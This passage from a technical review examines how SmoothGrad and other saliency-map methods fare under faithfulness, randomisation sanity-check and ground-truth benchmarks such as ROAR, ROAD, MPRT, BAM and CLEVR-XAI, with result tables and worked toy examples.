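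Removing scattered pixels also removes less information than removing a solid square. In a row of pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle value is easy to guess from its neighbours, but an eye inside a missing square is hard to guess from what surrounds it. Scattered removal can therefore lower the probability by making the picture strange, even though most of the evidence is still there. This could give a speckled map a better deletion score than a denoised one.

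The fill is also a problem. Black pixels hide nothing on a black ball, grey pixels may resemble fog or fur, and blurring leaves large shapes visible. Schinagl and colleagues average their results over all three fills, which reduces the dependence on any one of them. But all three produce unnatural images, so the average still doesn't show how the network would respond to a real photograph that lacked the evidence.

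The same problem can arise in AHA, which trains a second network to produce maps with good insertion and deletion scores. The AHA paper warns that ranking single pixels during training could teach this network to exploit high-frequency artefacts, so AHA ranks square regions 8 to 32 pixels wide and penalises isolated peaks. On a vision transformer, three further optimisation steps on each test image raised the insertion score from 0.611 to 0.649 and lowered the deletion score from 0.138 to 0.121. Integrated Gradients scored 0.554 for insertion and 0.186 for deletion.

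AHA's lead is weak evidence of faithfulness, since the method optimises the tests used to judge it. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are proxies, and they also evaluated AHA with tests that it doesn't optimise.

### SmoothGrad against Integrated Gradients

The ERIG paper has the broadest recent comparison that includes SmoothGrad. These are the ImageNet results for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients (IG), with the same settings as for the noise scores. Higher is better for insertion and AIC, and lower is better for deletion:

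| Network | Insertion: IG | Insertion: SmoothGrad | AIC: IG | AIC: SmoothGrad | Deletion: IG | Deletion: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.395 | 0.183 | 0.684 | 0.401 | 0.388 | 0.514 |
| EfficientNet | 0.359 | 0.252 | 0.788 | 0.612 | 0.477 | 0.544 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.169 | 0.077 | 0.602 | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.560 |
| ViT-Base | 0.535 | 0.367 | 0.815 | 0.580 | 0.649 | 0.798 |
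| EVA-02 | 0.561 | 0.385 | 0.874 | 0.688 | 0.726 | 0.828 |
| DeiT3 | 0.644 | 0.429 | 0.851 | 0.607 | 0.679 | 0.778 |

SmoothGrad did worse on all three tests for all six ImageNet networks and for the five networks that classified cats and dogs. Yet it had the better noise score on each of the six ImageNet networks, so a lower noise estimate doesn't guarantee a better ranking of the pixels.

The comparison doesn't include the raw gradient, which is what SmoothGrad smooths, so it can't show whether smoothing damaged the pixel ranking. In tests by Muzellec and colleagues that do include the raw gradient, SmoothGrad did slightly better than it on all three networks.

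### What multiplying by the input does to the comparison

Integrated Gradients multiplies its averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. SmoothGrad usually omits this multiplication. Bykov and colleagues define it as only the average of the maps for the noisy copies of the image. The ERIG paper doesn't specify whether its SmoothGrad maps include the multiplication.

This matters because insertion and deletion also move each pixel between its original value and the fill. For a model that is roughly linear, changing pixel $i$ from $x_i$ to $r_i$ lowers the score by about

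$$(x_i-r_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The tests therefore favour the product over the gradient alone. The linear model $f=3a+b$, with $a=0.1$, $b=0.9$ and a fill of 0, has no noise, and SmoothGrad recovers its gradient exactly.

| | Value for $a$ | Value for $b$ | First pixel removed | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 | $a$ | 0.45 | 0.75 |
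| Integrated Gradients | 0.3 | 0.9 | $b$ | 0.15 | 1.05 |

Integrated Gradients does better than SmoothGrad on both tests, although both maps are correct. SmoothGrad shows how much the model's score changes per unit of change in a pixel's brightness, and Integrated Gradients shows how much each pixel contributes to the score compared with a black baseline.

The factor can also change the sign of a pixel's value in the map. If a pixel is darker than a grey fill and has a negative derivative, restoring it darkens the image there and raises the score. The product of the two negative numbers is positive, so the multiplied map ranks the pixel high, while a signed SmoothGrad map without the factor ranks it near the bottom.

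It is unclear how much of SmoothGrad's deficit comes from this. IDGI and ERIG don't multiply by the input difference either, and both beat Integrated Gradients on insertion and deletion on ResNet101. But they discard the sign of the gradient. When Myana and colleagues put the sign back into ERIG, its insertion score on ResNet101 fell from 0.489 to 0.311 and its deletion score rose from 0.327 to 0.700. They explain that contributions with opposite signs cancel along the path, so a pixel can get a low value even though removing it changes the output. SmoothGrad's signed averaging can cancel contributions in the same way.

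Another possible cause is the noise level. Bykov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% pushes many images across the network's decision boundary and significantly reduces its accuracy. SmoothGrad may then describe a smoothed model that behaves quite differently from the original model, which is the one that insertion and deletion test.

To separate these explanations, an evaluation needs to test the raw gradient and SmoothGrad both with and without the multiplication, using the same treatment of signs and the same fill. It should also include the average gradient along the path, which is Integrated Gradients without its outside factor.

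### Infidelity

The measure that Yeh and colleagues call infidelity uses the attribution values themselves. It asks how well the map predicts the change in the model's output when a random perturbation $I$ is subtracted from the image:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^{T}\Phi(x)-\big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

The first term multiplies each pixel's change by its attribution value and adds the results. The second is the actual change in the output. Infidelity is their average squared difference, so lower is better.

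The size of the perturbations can determine whether a raw or smoothed gradient has lower infidelity. For the function $x+0.1\sin(50x)$ at $x=0$, the raw slope is 6 and the smoothed slope is 1. With Gaussian perturbations of standard deviation 0.1, the raw slope has an infidelity of 0.255 and the smoothed slope 0.005. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the raw slope's infidelity is below $10^{-10}$ and the smoothed slope's is $2.5\times10^{-5}$.

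For Gaussian perturbations, the map with the lowest possible infidelity is exactly the average gradient over images perturbed by the same noise, which is what signed SmoothGrad estimates with many noisy copies. This follows from the identity that makes SmoothGrad equal to the slope from C-LIME. If an evaluator tests signed SmoothGrad with the same Gaussian noise that produced it, no other map can therefore score better, apart from sampling error.

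Yeh and colleagues give a more general condition for when smoothing helps. They prove that the infidelity of a smoothed map is at most a constant times the average infidelity of the unsmoothed maps at nearby images. The constant falls below 1 if the model responds similarly to the perturbation throughout the neighbourhood and the maps vary enough for their errors to cancel. In the example, perturbations of about 0.1 meet this condition, but those of about 0.001 don't, because the model's response to them changes sign within the neighbourhood.

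The guarantee only compares the smoothed map with an average over the neighbourhood, so the raw map of a particular image can still be better. It also doesn't apply to maps of absolute values, which can't predict whether the output will rise or fall.

The multiplication by the input difference also affects infidelity, which already multiplies the map by the perturbation. In the linear example, setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 0.3. Multiplying SmoothGrad's value of 3 by the perturbation of 0.1 gives this drop correctly. The Integrated Gradients value of 0.3 already includes the factor of 0.1, so multiplying by 0.1 again gives a drop of only 0.03. An evaluator should divide the Integrated Gradients map by the input difference before computing infidelity.

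A related test, faithfulness correlation, replaces random groups of pixels and correlates the drop in the model's output with each group's total attribution. Bykov and colleagues used it on 256 images of digits pasted onto photographs. SmoothGrad barely changed the average correlation, which was 0.341 for the raw gradient and 0.347 after smoothing, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 across images. NoiseGrad reached 0.364 and FusionGrad 0.370. On the same images, SmoothGrad made the map more stable and increased its overlap with the digit, evidently without making it much better at predicting the model's response. However, the test used absolute values, which discard some of the information needed for that prediction.

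### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of unnatural inputs with ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered training images. They then measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop in accuracy means that the map ranked more informative pixels first. Because the new network was trained on images with replaced pixels, the drop is no longer explained by unfamiliar inputs.

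They did this on ImageNet and on sets of bird and food photographs, replacing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels. They trained five networks for each fraction, so testing one kind of map on one data set takes 25 networks.

When 90% of the pixels were replaced at random, a retrained network still classified about 63.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, so the remaining 10% contained a lot of evidence. Low accuracy in a deletion test without retraining therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence is gone.

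In this test, the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than random: networks retrained without the pixels they ranked highest were more accurate than networks retrained after random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients, helped little and didn't fix this. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages their squares, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did much better and clearly beat the random ranking.

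Later results support the first half of that finding better than the second. In Kim and colleagues' retraining test, SmoothGrad practically tied with a random order. In Muzellec and colleagues' tests, which did not involve retraining, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad led the unfiltered maps on ResNet50 but did worse than the raw gradient on ConvNeXt. Their advantage seems to depend on the network, the test or both.

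Retraining itself can also make a faithful map score badly. Suppose again that two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map ranks the first pixel highest and gives the second a score of zero. When ROAR removes the first pixel and retrains, the new network learns from the second and loses no accuracy, so ROAR scores the faithful map as useless. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly interchangeable, which puts fine, scattered maps at a disadvantage. If a map covers whole patches, ROAR removes a pixel together with its substitutes.

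A clean map can instead score badly because its shape reveals the class. If the map covers a gazelle precisely, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a grey gazelle on a background of grass. The new network can learn to recognise the silhouette, and its high accuracy then counts against the map. Even if people can't recognise the shape, the mask may reveal which class the original classifier chose, because it comes from that classifier.

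### Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, studied this leakage and proposed ROAD, "remove and debias". Their analysis showed that the shape of the removed area strongly affects the results and helps explain why evaluations contradict each other. ROAD makes the removed area harder to recognise by estimating each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

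$$x_i=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}w_{ij}x_j+\text{noise}$$

ROAD fills in each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for each of the four nearest and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together. It adds a small amount of noise so that the filled area isn't too smooth. Because the result looks less artificial than a flat fill, ROAD skips retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%.

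The test can remove the most important pixels first, which should lower accuracy quickly, or the least important first, which should keep accuracy high for as long as possible. Rong and colleagues found that the two orders gave more consistent rankings of the methods with this fill than with a constant one.

Trędowicz and colleagues published ROAD results for SmoothGrad in 2026. They kept the top 10% of pixels, estimated all the others from them, and measured the average probability of the target class. On the same images and maps, they also replaced pixels with the average colour, starting with the least important, and measured the area under the probability curve up to 90% removal. Higher is better in every column:

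| Map | ROAD, top 10% kept: ViT-B/16 | ROAD, top 10% kept: DeiT-III | Average colour, least important first: ViT-B/16 | Average colour, least important first: DeiT-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 27.5 | 29.4 | 41.7 | 28.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 14.3 | 13.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 | 44.7 |
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 71.6 |

SmoothGrad has the lowest ROAD score of the ten methods compared on ViT-B/16 and of the nine compared on DeiT-III. When the fill is the average colour, it slightly beats Integrated Gradients on DeiT-III. Both tests use the same maps, so the reversal comes from the fill and the number of pixels that remain. SEAMS scores best throughout, but it searches directly for pixels that preserve the output, which is close to what both tests measure.

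The table also gives rough evidence that the multiplication and the integration along the path both seem to matter. Gradient × Input, which multiplies without integrating, beats SmoothGrad under ROAD but falls far short of Integrated Gradients. With the average colour on DeiT-III, it is well behind SmoothGrad.

Imputation can also bias the comparison, in favour of maps whose top pixels are scattered. Suppose a map ranks every third pixel in every third row highest. Keeping only those pixels retains 11% of the image, and filling the gaps from neighbours produces a low-resolution copy of the whole photograph. A smooth map with the same number of top pixels in one region produces a sharp patch surrounded by a blur. The scattered map could score higher even if its ranking had nothing to do with the model. To tell whether SmoothGrad's low ROAD score reflects a bad ranking or just a less scattered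 one, the evaluator needs two controls that don't depend on the model. One ranks the pixels at random, and the other ranks them by random values blurred until they are as smooth as SmoothGrad's map.

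## Does the denoised map still depend on what the model learned?

If a method produces the same map for a trained network and an untrained copy with random weights, the map can't explain anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The tests matter for denoising because a method could produce a clean map by keeping the photograph's outlines and discarding whatever depended on the weights.

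### Random weights and random labels

The first test replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the maps of the same image before and after. In the cascading version, researchers randomise the output layer first and work towards the input, making a new map at each step. In another version, they randomise only one layer. Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. They also used a convolutional network and a fully connected network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

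They compared the maps with four measures. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels, one ranking them by absolute value and the other by signed value. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns of brightness patch by patch, and the fourth measure compares the directions of edges. All four are 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The raw gradient changed substantially as the weights were randomized, but Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed on any network. For a bone X-ray, its maps from a trained network and from one with completely random weights were practically indistinguishable. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of randomization, and the absolute values kept much of their order, but the rank correlation of the signed values fell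 to zero almost immediately.

The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until its predictions match the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. The network can only do this by memorising those images, so its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit.

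However, two networks trained on the same correct labels also have different gradients. The signal-to-noise ratios that Woerl and colleagues measured for the raw gradient, 0.44 to 0.59, imply a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 to 0.24 between the gradients of two such networks. A low similarity after shuffling the labels is therefore good evidence that the map depends on what the model learned only if it is clearly lower than the similarity between two normally trained networks.

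### How a clean map can act as an edge detector

SmoothGrad's map also changes a lot when the model's weights are randomized. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that the map then looks like the output of a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, so these edges come from the image and the network's architecture.

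Adebayo and colleagues explain the effect with a network that has one convolutional filter, a ReLU, and an output that adds up all the units. In one dimension, with filter weights $w_{-1}, w_0, w_1$, the gradient at pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}a_{j-k}\,w_k$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is active and 0 otherwise. In a uniform area, neighbouring units are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same everywhere. It can change only where the pattern of active units changes, which tends to happen at edges.

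For example, take the arbitrary weights −1, −1 and 1 and a row of pixels with an edge in the middle:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the unit centred on pixel 4 is active, because −1 − 1 + 4 = 2. The map marks the edge even though the filter has learned nothing. If a randomised layer above multiplied the output by −2, every sign in the map would flip, but the ranking of pixels by absolute value would stay the same. This may partly explain why signed and absolute comparisons disagree so much in the real networks.

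Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that deeper networks behave similarly. If they do, the speckle in a raw map may hide the outline, and SmoothGrad may reveal it by averaging the speckle away. A figure of denoised maps should therefore also show a map made by the same method from a randomised network and the output of an ordinary edge detector.

Multiplying a saliency map by the input image also adds the image's outlines to the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that this makes the resulting maps similar whatever the model's weights are. A denoising method that includes this step needs a test without it.

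### Noise makes a map look more dependent on the model

The weight test treats a low similarity as a good sign, but noise lowers the similarity of any two maps. Suppose a method's map always contains the same outline, whether the weights are trained or random. The outline has variance 1, and each map adds its own independent noise with variance $v$. The correlation between the two maps is then

$$\frac{1}{1+v}$$

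With $v=9$, the correlation is 0.10, so the map seems to depend almost entirely on the weights. If averaging over $n$ copies with independent noise divides $v$ by $n$, the unchanged outline reappears:

| Copies averaged for each map | Noise variance left | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 |

A noise-free method whose trained and random maps have a correlation of 0.30 produces a map that does change with the weights. The noisy method still scores better until averaging removes enough of the noise.

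One way to correct for this is to divide the test result by the correlation between two maps of the same trained network, each made with fresh noise. That correlation would also be 0.10 here, so the ratio is 1, which correctly shows that the outline didn't change. The raw gradient uses no random draws, so its two maps could come from two slightly noisy copies of the image.

But this correction makes sense only if the speckle is an error. If the aim is to describe how the network responds to tiny changes in its input, a change in the speckle after randomisation shows that the map really does depend on the model. Removing the speckle first would make this a test of the smoothed model instead.

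### The criticism by Binder and colleagues

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, proved that the similarity measures favour noise. For a patch in maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM is

$$\frac{(2m_Am_B+k_1)\,(2c+k_2)}{(m_A^2+m_B^2+k_1)\,(v_A+v_B+k_2)}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the means of the two patches, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are their variances, $c$ is their covariance, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. If the means and variances are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. Unrelated random maps reach this minimum. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between normalised maps.

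Their second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low value both before and after randomisation. Skip connections also carry information past the randomised layers. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores for an image stayed strongly correlated with the original scores.

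Large activations also tend to keep their influence when weights are randomized. Suppose two groups of activations, equal in size, feed into a unit with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their theorem, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. A map can therefore keep highlighting the same regions because the network still responds to them, even if the network's predictions are now useless.

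Binder and colleagues also found that the test's results conflict with those from occlusion. On three ImageNet networks, they blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image and measured the drop in the predicted probability. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it does poorly when the weights are randomised. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit, also clearly beat both methods.

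This result is weaker evidence for Guided Backpropagation than it seems. Blurring changes an image most at edges and fine textures, so a method that marks edges would highlight the regions that blurring alters most. Running a plain edge detector through the same occlusion test would show how large this advantage is.

They conclude that the weight test should be used only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass. They don't dispute the original principle that a map should change when the model's behaviour does.

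### Two revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test, which they call the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), in two ways. One version randomises the network from the input upwards, and the other compares the trained network only with a fully random one. Both avoid the problem of intact lower layers.

Smooth MPRT averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the maps from the original and randomized models. On ImageNet, this strongly raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods, including SmoothGrad, as expected if noise had been lowering their scores, but it barely changed the SSIM of Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removed explains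 little of the difference between methods.

When an evaluator applies Smooth MPRT to the raw gradient, the test's averaging turns the map into a SmoothGrad map, so the test measures SmoothGrad rather than the raw gradient. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the test blurs the distinction between methods like SmoothGrad and their baselines, and that removing noise first may give unrepresentative results. Evaluators therefore can't use Smooth MPRT to determine whether a raw or a denoised map depends more on the weights.

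Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures the relative increase in complexity from the trained network's map $e$ to the fully random network's map $\hat e$:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The complexity $\xi$ is histogram entropy with 100 bins, and a rise from 2 to 3 gives a score of 0.5. The idea is that a random network's predictions are less certain, so its map should be less informative. Scoring the rise makes it hard for random maps to score well, because their entropy is high from the start and hardly rises.

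A map can depend on the weights even if randomising them doesn't make it more complex. If randomisation moved all the attribution from a gazelle to the sky but left the histogram unchanged, the score would be 0. The test can also penalise a noisy map, because entropy can't exceed about 4.6 with 100 bins and has little room to rise if it starts near this limit.

The rankings changed a lot between the original test and Efficient MPRT. Guided Backpropagation moved above the raw gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original result. No method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and data set. Random maps generally ranked lower than before, but in some settings SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or a version of LRP ranked slightly below them. Either those methods' maps depend little on what the model learned in those settings, or the rise in entropy is a poor measure of that dependence.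 The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Hedström and colleagues argue that their tests, Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT, are more reliable than the original. They scored each test from 0 to 1 for giving consistent results after small disturbances and different results after large ones. Averaged over their 16 comparisons, the original test scores 0.61, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and Efficient MPRT 0.65. On the two ImageNet networks, where denoising matters most, the averages are 0.62, 0.63 and 0.62, which is almost no improvement. A test can also be consistent without measuring the right thing.

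### What a pass and a failure show

A map that hardly changes when the whole network is randomized fails the test and is no use for debugging, because it would look the same whatever the network had learned. A partial change is harder to interpret because the test has no agreed threshold. Adebayo and colleagues say that Guided Backpropagation fails, while Hedström and colleagues say that all the methods they tested pass, since every map changed at least a little.

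The test's result also depends on the images. If a photograph contains only one object, the maps from trained and random networks may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) instead used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. With these images, both the raw gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed, so the original test gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

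Passing the sanity check is much weaker evidence than failing it. Adebayo and colleagues compared raw gradient maps with random Gaussian ones and got values within 0.002 of zero on all four measures, so randomly generated maps would pass almost perfectly. A small modification can also make a method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gets Gradient × Input and LRP to pass by making the classes compete and setting irrelevant attribution values to zero. The paper calls for subtler tests that disrupt the network less.

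A map can pass the randomisation test by depending entirely on the model's weights and still be wrong. For the linear model $f=3a+b$, a method that swapped the two weights would give $a$ the value 1 and $b$ the value 3. Its map would change whenever the weights did, so it would pass, but it would always rank the two pixels in the wrong order. Some researchers still read too much into a pass. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low similarity after randomisation and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

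## What can stand in for a known correct map?

A saliency map can change with the network's weights and still be wrong, and detecting that error requires a correct map for comparison. Nobody has one for an ordinary trained network, because the training data contain a label for each image but no record of which pixels the network relies on. If the map for a fireboat highlights the water, we can't tell by looking at the map whether it is wrong or the network recognises fireboats by the water.

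Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind AdaptGrad, point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that this problem comes with the main use of saliency maps. People use the maps to find clues they didn't anticipate, such as a timestamp that a cancer centre prints on its X-rays. If they had a list of such clues, they could simply test the network on images with and without them.

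The correct map also depends on which classification it is meant to explain. Elisha and colleagues give the example of fur texture, which may explain why a network classified an image as "husky" rather than "shih-tzu" but not why it classified the image as a dog rather than a cat.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. They either mark the object in ordinary photographs or build images in which they control where the useful evidence is.

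### Scoring a map against a marked object

Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap score used earlier for ERIG, is the area shared by the mask and the object divided by the total area they cover. The mask contains the pixels with values above a threshold. The pointing game checks only whether the pixel with the highest value lies on the object. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, caution that always pointing at the centre of the photograph already scores well.

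They propose two other measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the object $O$:

$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in O}a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

For rank accuracy, one takes as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the object contains and counts what share of them lie on it.

The made-up map of 100 pixels from the section on visual inspection shows how differently noise affects these measures. The object covers 20 pixels, each with the value 4. The IoU here is an average over 19 thresholds, from 5% to 95% of the largest value.

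| Background | IoU | Pointing game | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 pixels at 0 | 1 | hit | 1 | 1 |
| 40 pixels at 0, 40 at 2 | 0.68 | hit | 0.50 | 1 |
| 40 pixels at 0, 39 at 2, one at 100 | 0 | miss | 0.31 | 0.95 |

The speckled map gets the maximum rank accuracy because all of the speckle is fainter than the object. A single outlier pixel lowers IoU from 0.68 to 0, although the other 99 pixels haven't changed.

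Myana and colleagues averaged IoU over the same 19 thresholds on ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with the object outlined pixel by pixel:

| Network | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 0.162 |
| EfficientNet | 0.064 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.083 | 0.136 | 0.162 |
| ViT-Base | 0.054 | 0.115 | 0.120 |
| EVA-02 | 0.053 | 0.104 | 0.132 |
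| DeiT3 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.118 |

SmoothGrad's maps overlapped the object better than Integrated Gradients' maps on all eleven networks, including the five for cats and dogs. However, they scored worse on insertion and deletion for every network.

Part of SmoothGrad's lead may come from how evenly its values are distributed. Suppose a map gives all 100 pixels of an object the value 1 and the background 0, so its IoU is 1. If 99 of the object's pixels drop to 0.22, the average IoU falls to 0.22, although the map still marks exactly the object. Methods with a few extreme values therefore score badly wherever those values are. Among methods other than ERIG on ResNet101, a lower Gini index, meaning more even values, always goes with a higher IoU. Rank accuracy would avoid this problem.

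Myana and colleagues also report pixel accuracy, the share of pixels on which the mask and the annotation agree. The methods' scores differ little, ranging from 0.629 to 0.658 on ResNet101. If an object covers a third of the image, even a mask that highlights nothing scores 0.67.

### When the evidence is in the background

All of these measures assume that the network uses the object, but it may rely on the background instead. Arras and colleagues note that image classifiers can fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and can wrongly identify a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape.

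If a network recognises huskies only by the snow around them, a faithful map of a husky photograph puts all its attribution on the snow, so its mass accuracy is 0. If the dog covers 40% of the pixels, a map that gives every pixel the same value gets 0.4. An edge detector that traces the dog could get close to 1, even though its map is the most misleading of the three.

When the background predicts the label perfectly, a network can rely on it but may also use the object, so the background isn't necessarily the correct map. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* treated the background as the correct answer for its images of birds against sky and dogs in bamboo. Zhou and colleagues checked a network trained on those images and found that it was accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone, and with both. Cutting out the animal doesn't completely remove its evidence either, because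 the hole left in the bamboo still has the shape of a dog.

### Pasted objects

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compare two networks trained on the same images, one to name the object in each image and the other to name the scene. Their data set, BAM, has 100,000 images, each made by pasting an object such as a dog or a backpack at a random place in a scene such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. The images cover every combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene.

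They then checked what each network needed:

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The scene network is a real case of a classifier that relies on the background. If its map highlights the dog, a localisation measure gives the map a high score even though the network doesn't need the dog. The object may still have some effect, since removing it slightly raised the network's accuracy and usually its confidence. Yang and Kim therefore require only that the dog have less attribution in the scene network than in the object network, not that it have none.

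The model contrast score is the difference between the two networks in average attribution on the object. A method that only traces outlines scores about 0. SmoothGrad scored higher than the raw gradient, and Grad-CAM was the only saliency map that scored higher than SmoothGrad.

The raw gradient, however, was among the best methods on two measures of false alarms. The first is how often the scene network's map gives the pasted object less attribution than the patch of scene it covers. For the second, Yang and Kim adjusted a pasted dog until it hardly changed a network's output, then counted how often the attribution in that area changed by less than 10%. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the raw gradient highlighted this dog in over 80% of images.

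The raw gradient may have done well with the adjusted dog partly because its map is speckled. In a map of pure random noise, the average over a 5,000-pixel area typically changes by only about 3% between two images, so such a map would pass nearly every time. Its contrast score would be 0, and it would give the pasted object less attribution about half the time. If SmoothGrad removes speckle that hides structure in the map, it makes both correct and mistaken highlights stand out more. That would explain why SmoothGrad scored higher on contrast but gave more false alarms, though Yang and Kim didn't test this.

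Another experiment used ten scene networks. The first was trained with a dog pasted into every image of one scene class, the second with dogs in two classes, and so on up to ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every class had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's attribution on the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's effect on accuracy. Attribution from the other saliency methods, including the raw gradient and SmoothGrad, changed much less, so denoising didn't make the map a good measure of how much the network depended on the dog.

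### Rendered scenes with questions

BAM's checks of the networks involve unusual images, such as an object on plain grey. Arras and colleagues avoid altering images by using a task where the question determines which object is relevant. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple shapes on a grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct region is that sphere. A question about another object in the same scene has a different correct region, so a map that always highlights every shape can't score well.

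The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues then scored the maps for the correct answers. Rank accuracy is for all simple questions, and the other columns show mass accuracy:

| Map | Mass, all questions | Rank, all questions | Mass, colour questions | Mass, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
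| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

This is the most direct evidence from planted data that SmoothGrad can improve on the raw gradient, but its advantage varies. SmoothGrad's lead in mass accuracy shrinks from 0.11 to 0.06 on the colour questions, which have the most certain correct region because only the object itself shows its colour. On large objects, the raw gradient is slightly ahead. When Arras and colleagues counted all the shapes as correct, SmoothGrad's rank accuracy was a little lower than the raw gradient's (0.34 against 0.36).

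SmoothGrad also needed settings chosen by checking its maps against the correct answers, which aren't available when explaining an ordinary network. It did best with 300 noisy copies and 5% noise. With at most 100 copies and at least 10% noise, closer to what Smilkov and colleagues recommend, it would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy and 0.08 in rank accuracy, which is nearly all of its lead in mass accuracy and about half of its lead in rank accuracy.

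Every method had the same options, including ten ways of combining the colour channels. The combinations that gave the highest mass accuracy used squared values, which give strong pixels more weight relative to weak speckle. In the made-up example, squaring the second map's values raises its mass accuracy from 0.50 to 0.67 without changing the ranking of its pixels.

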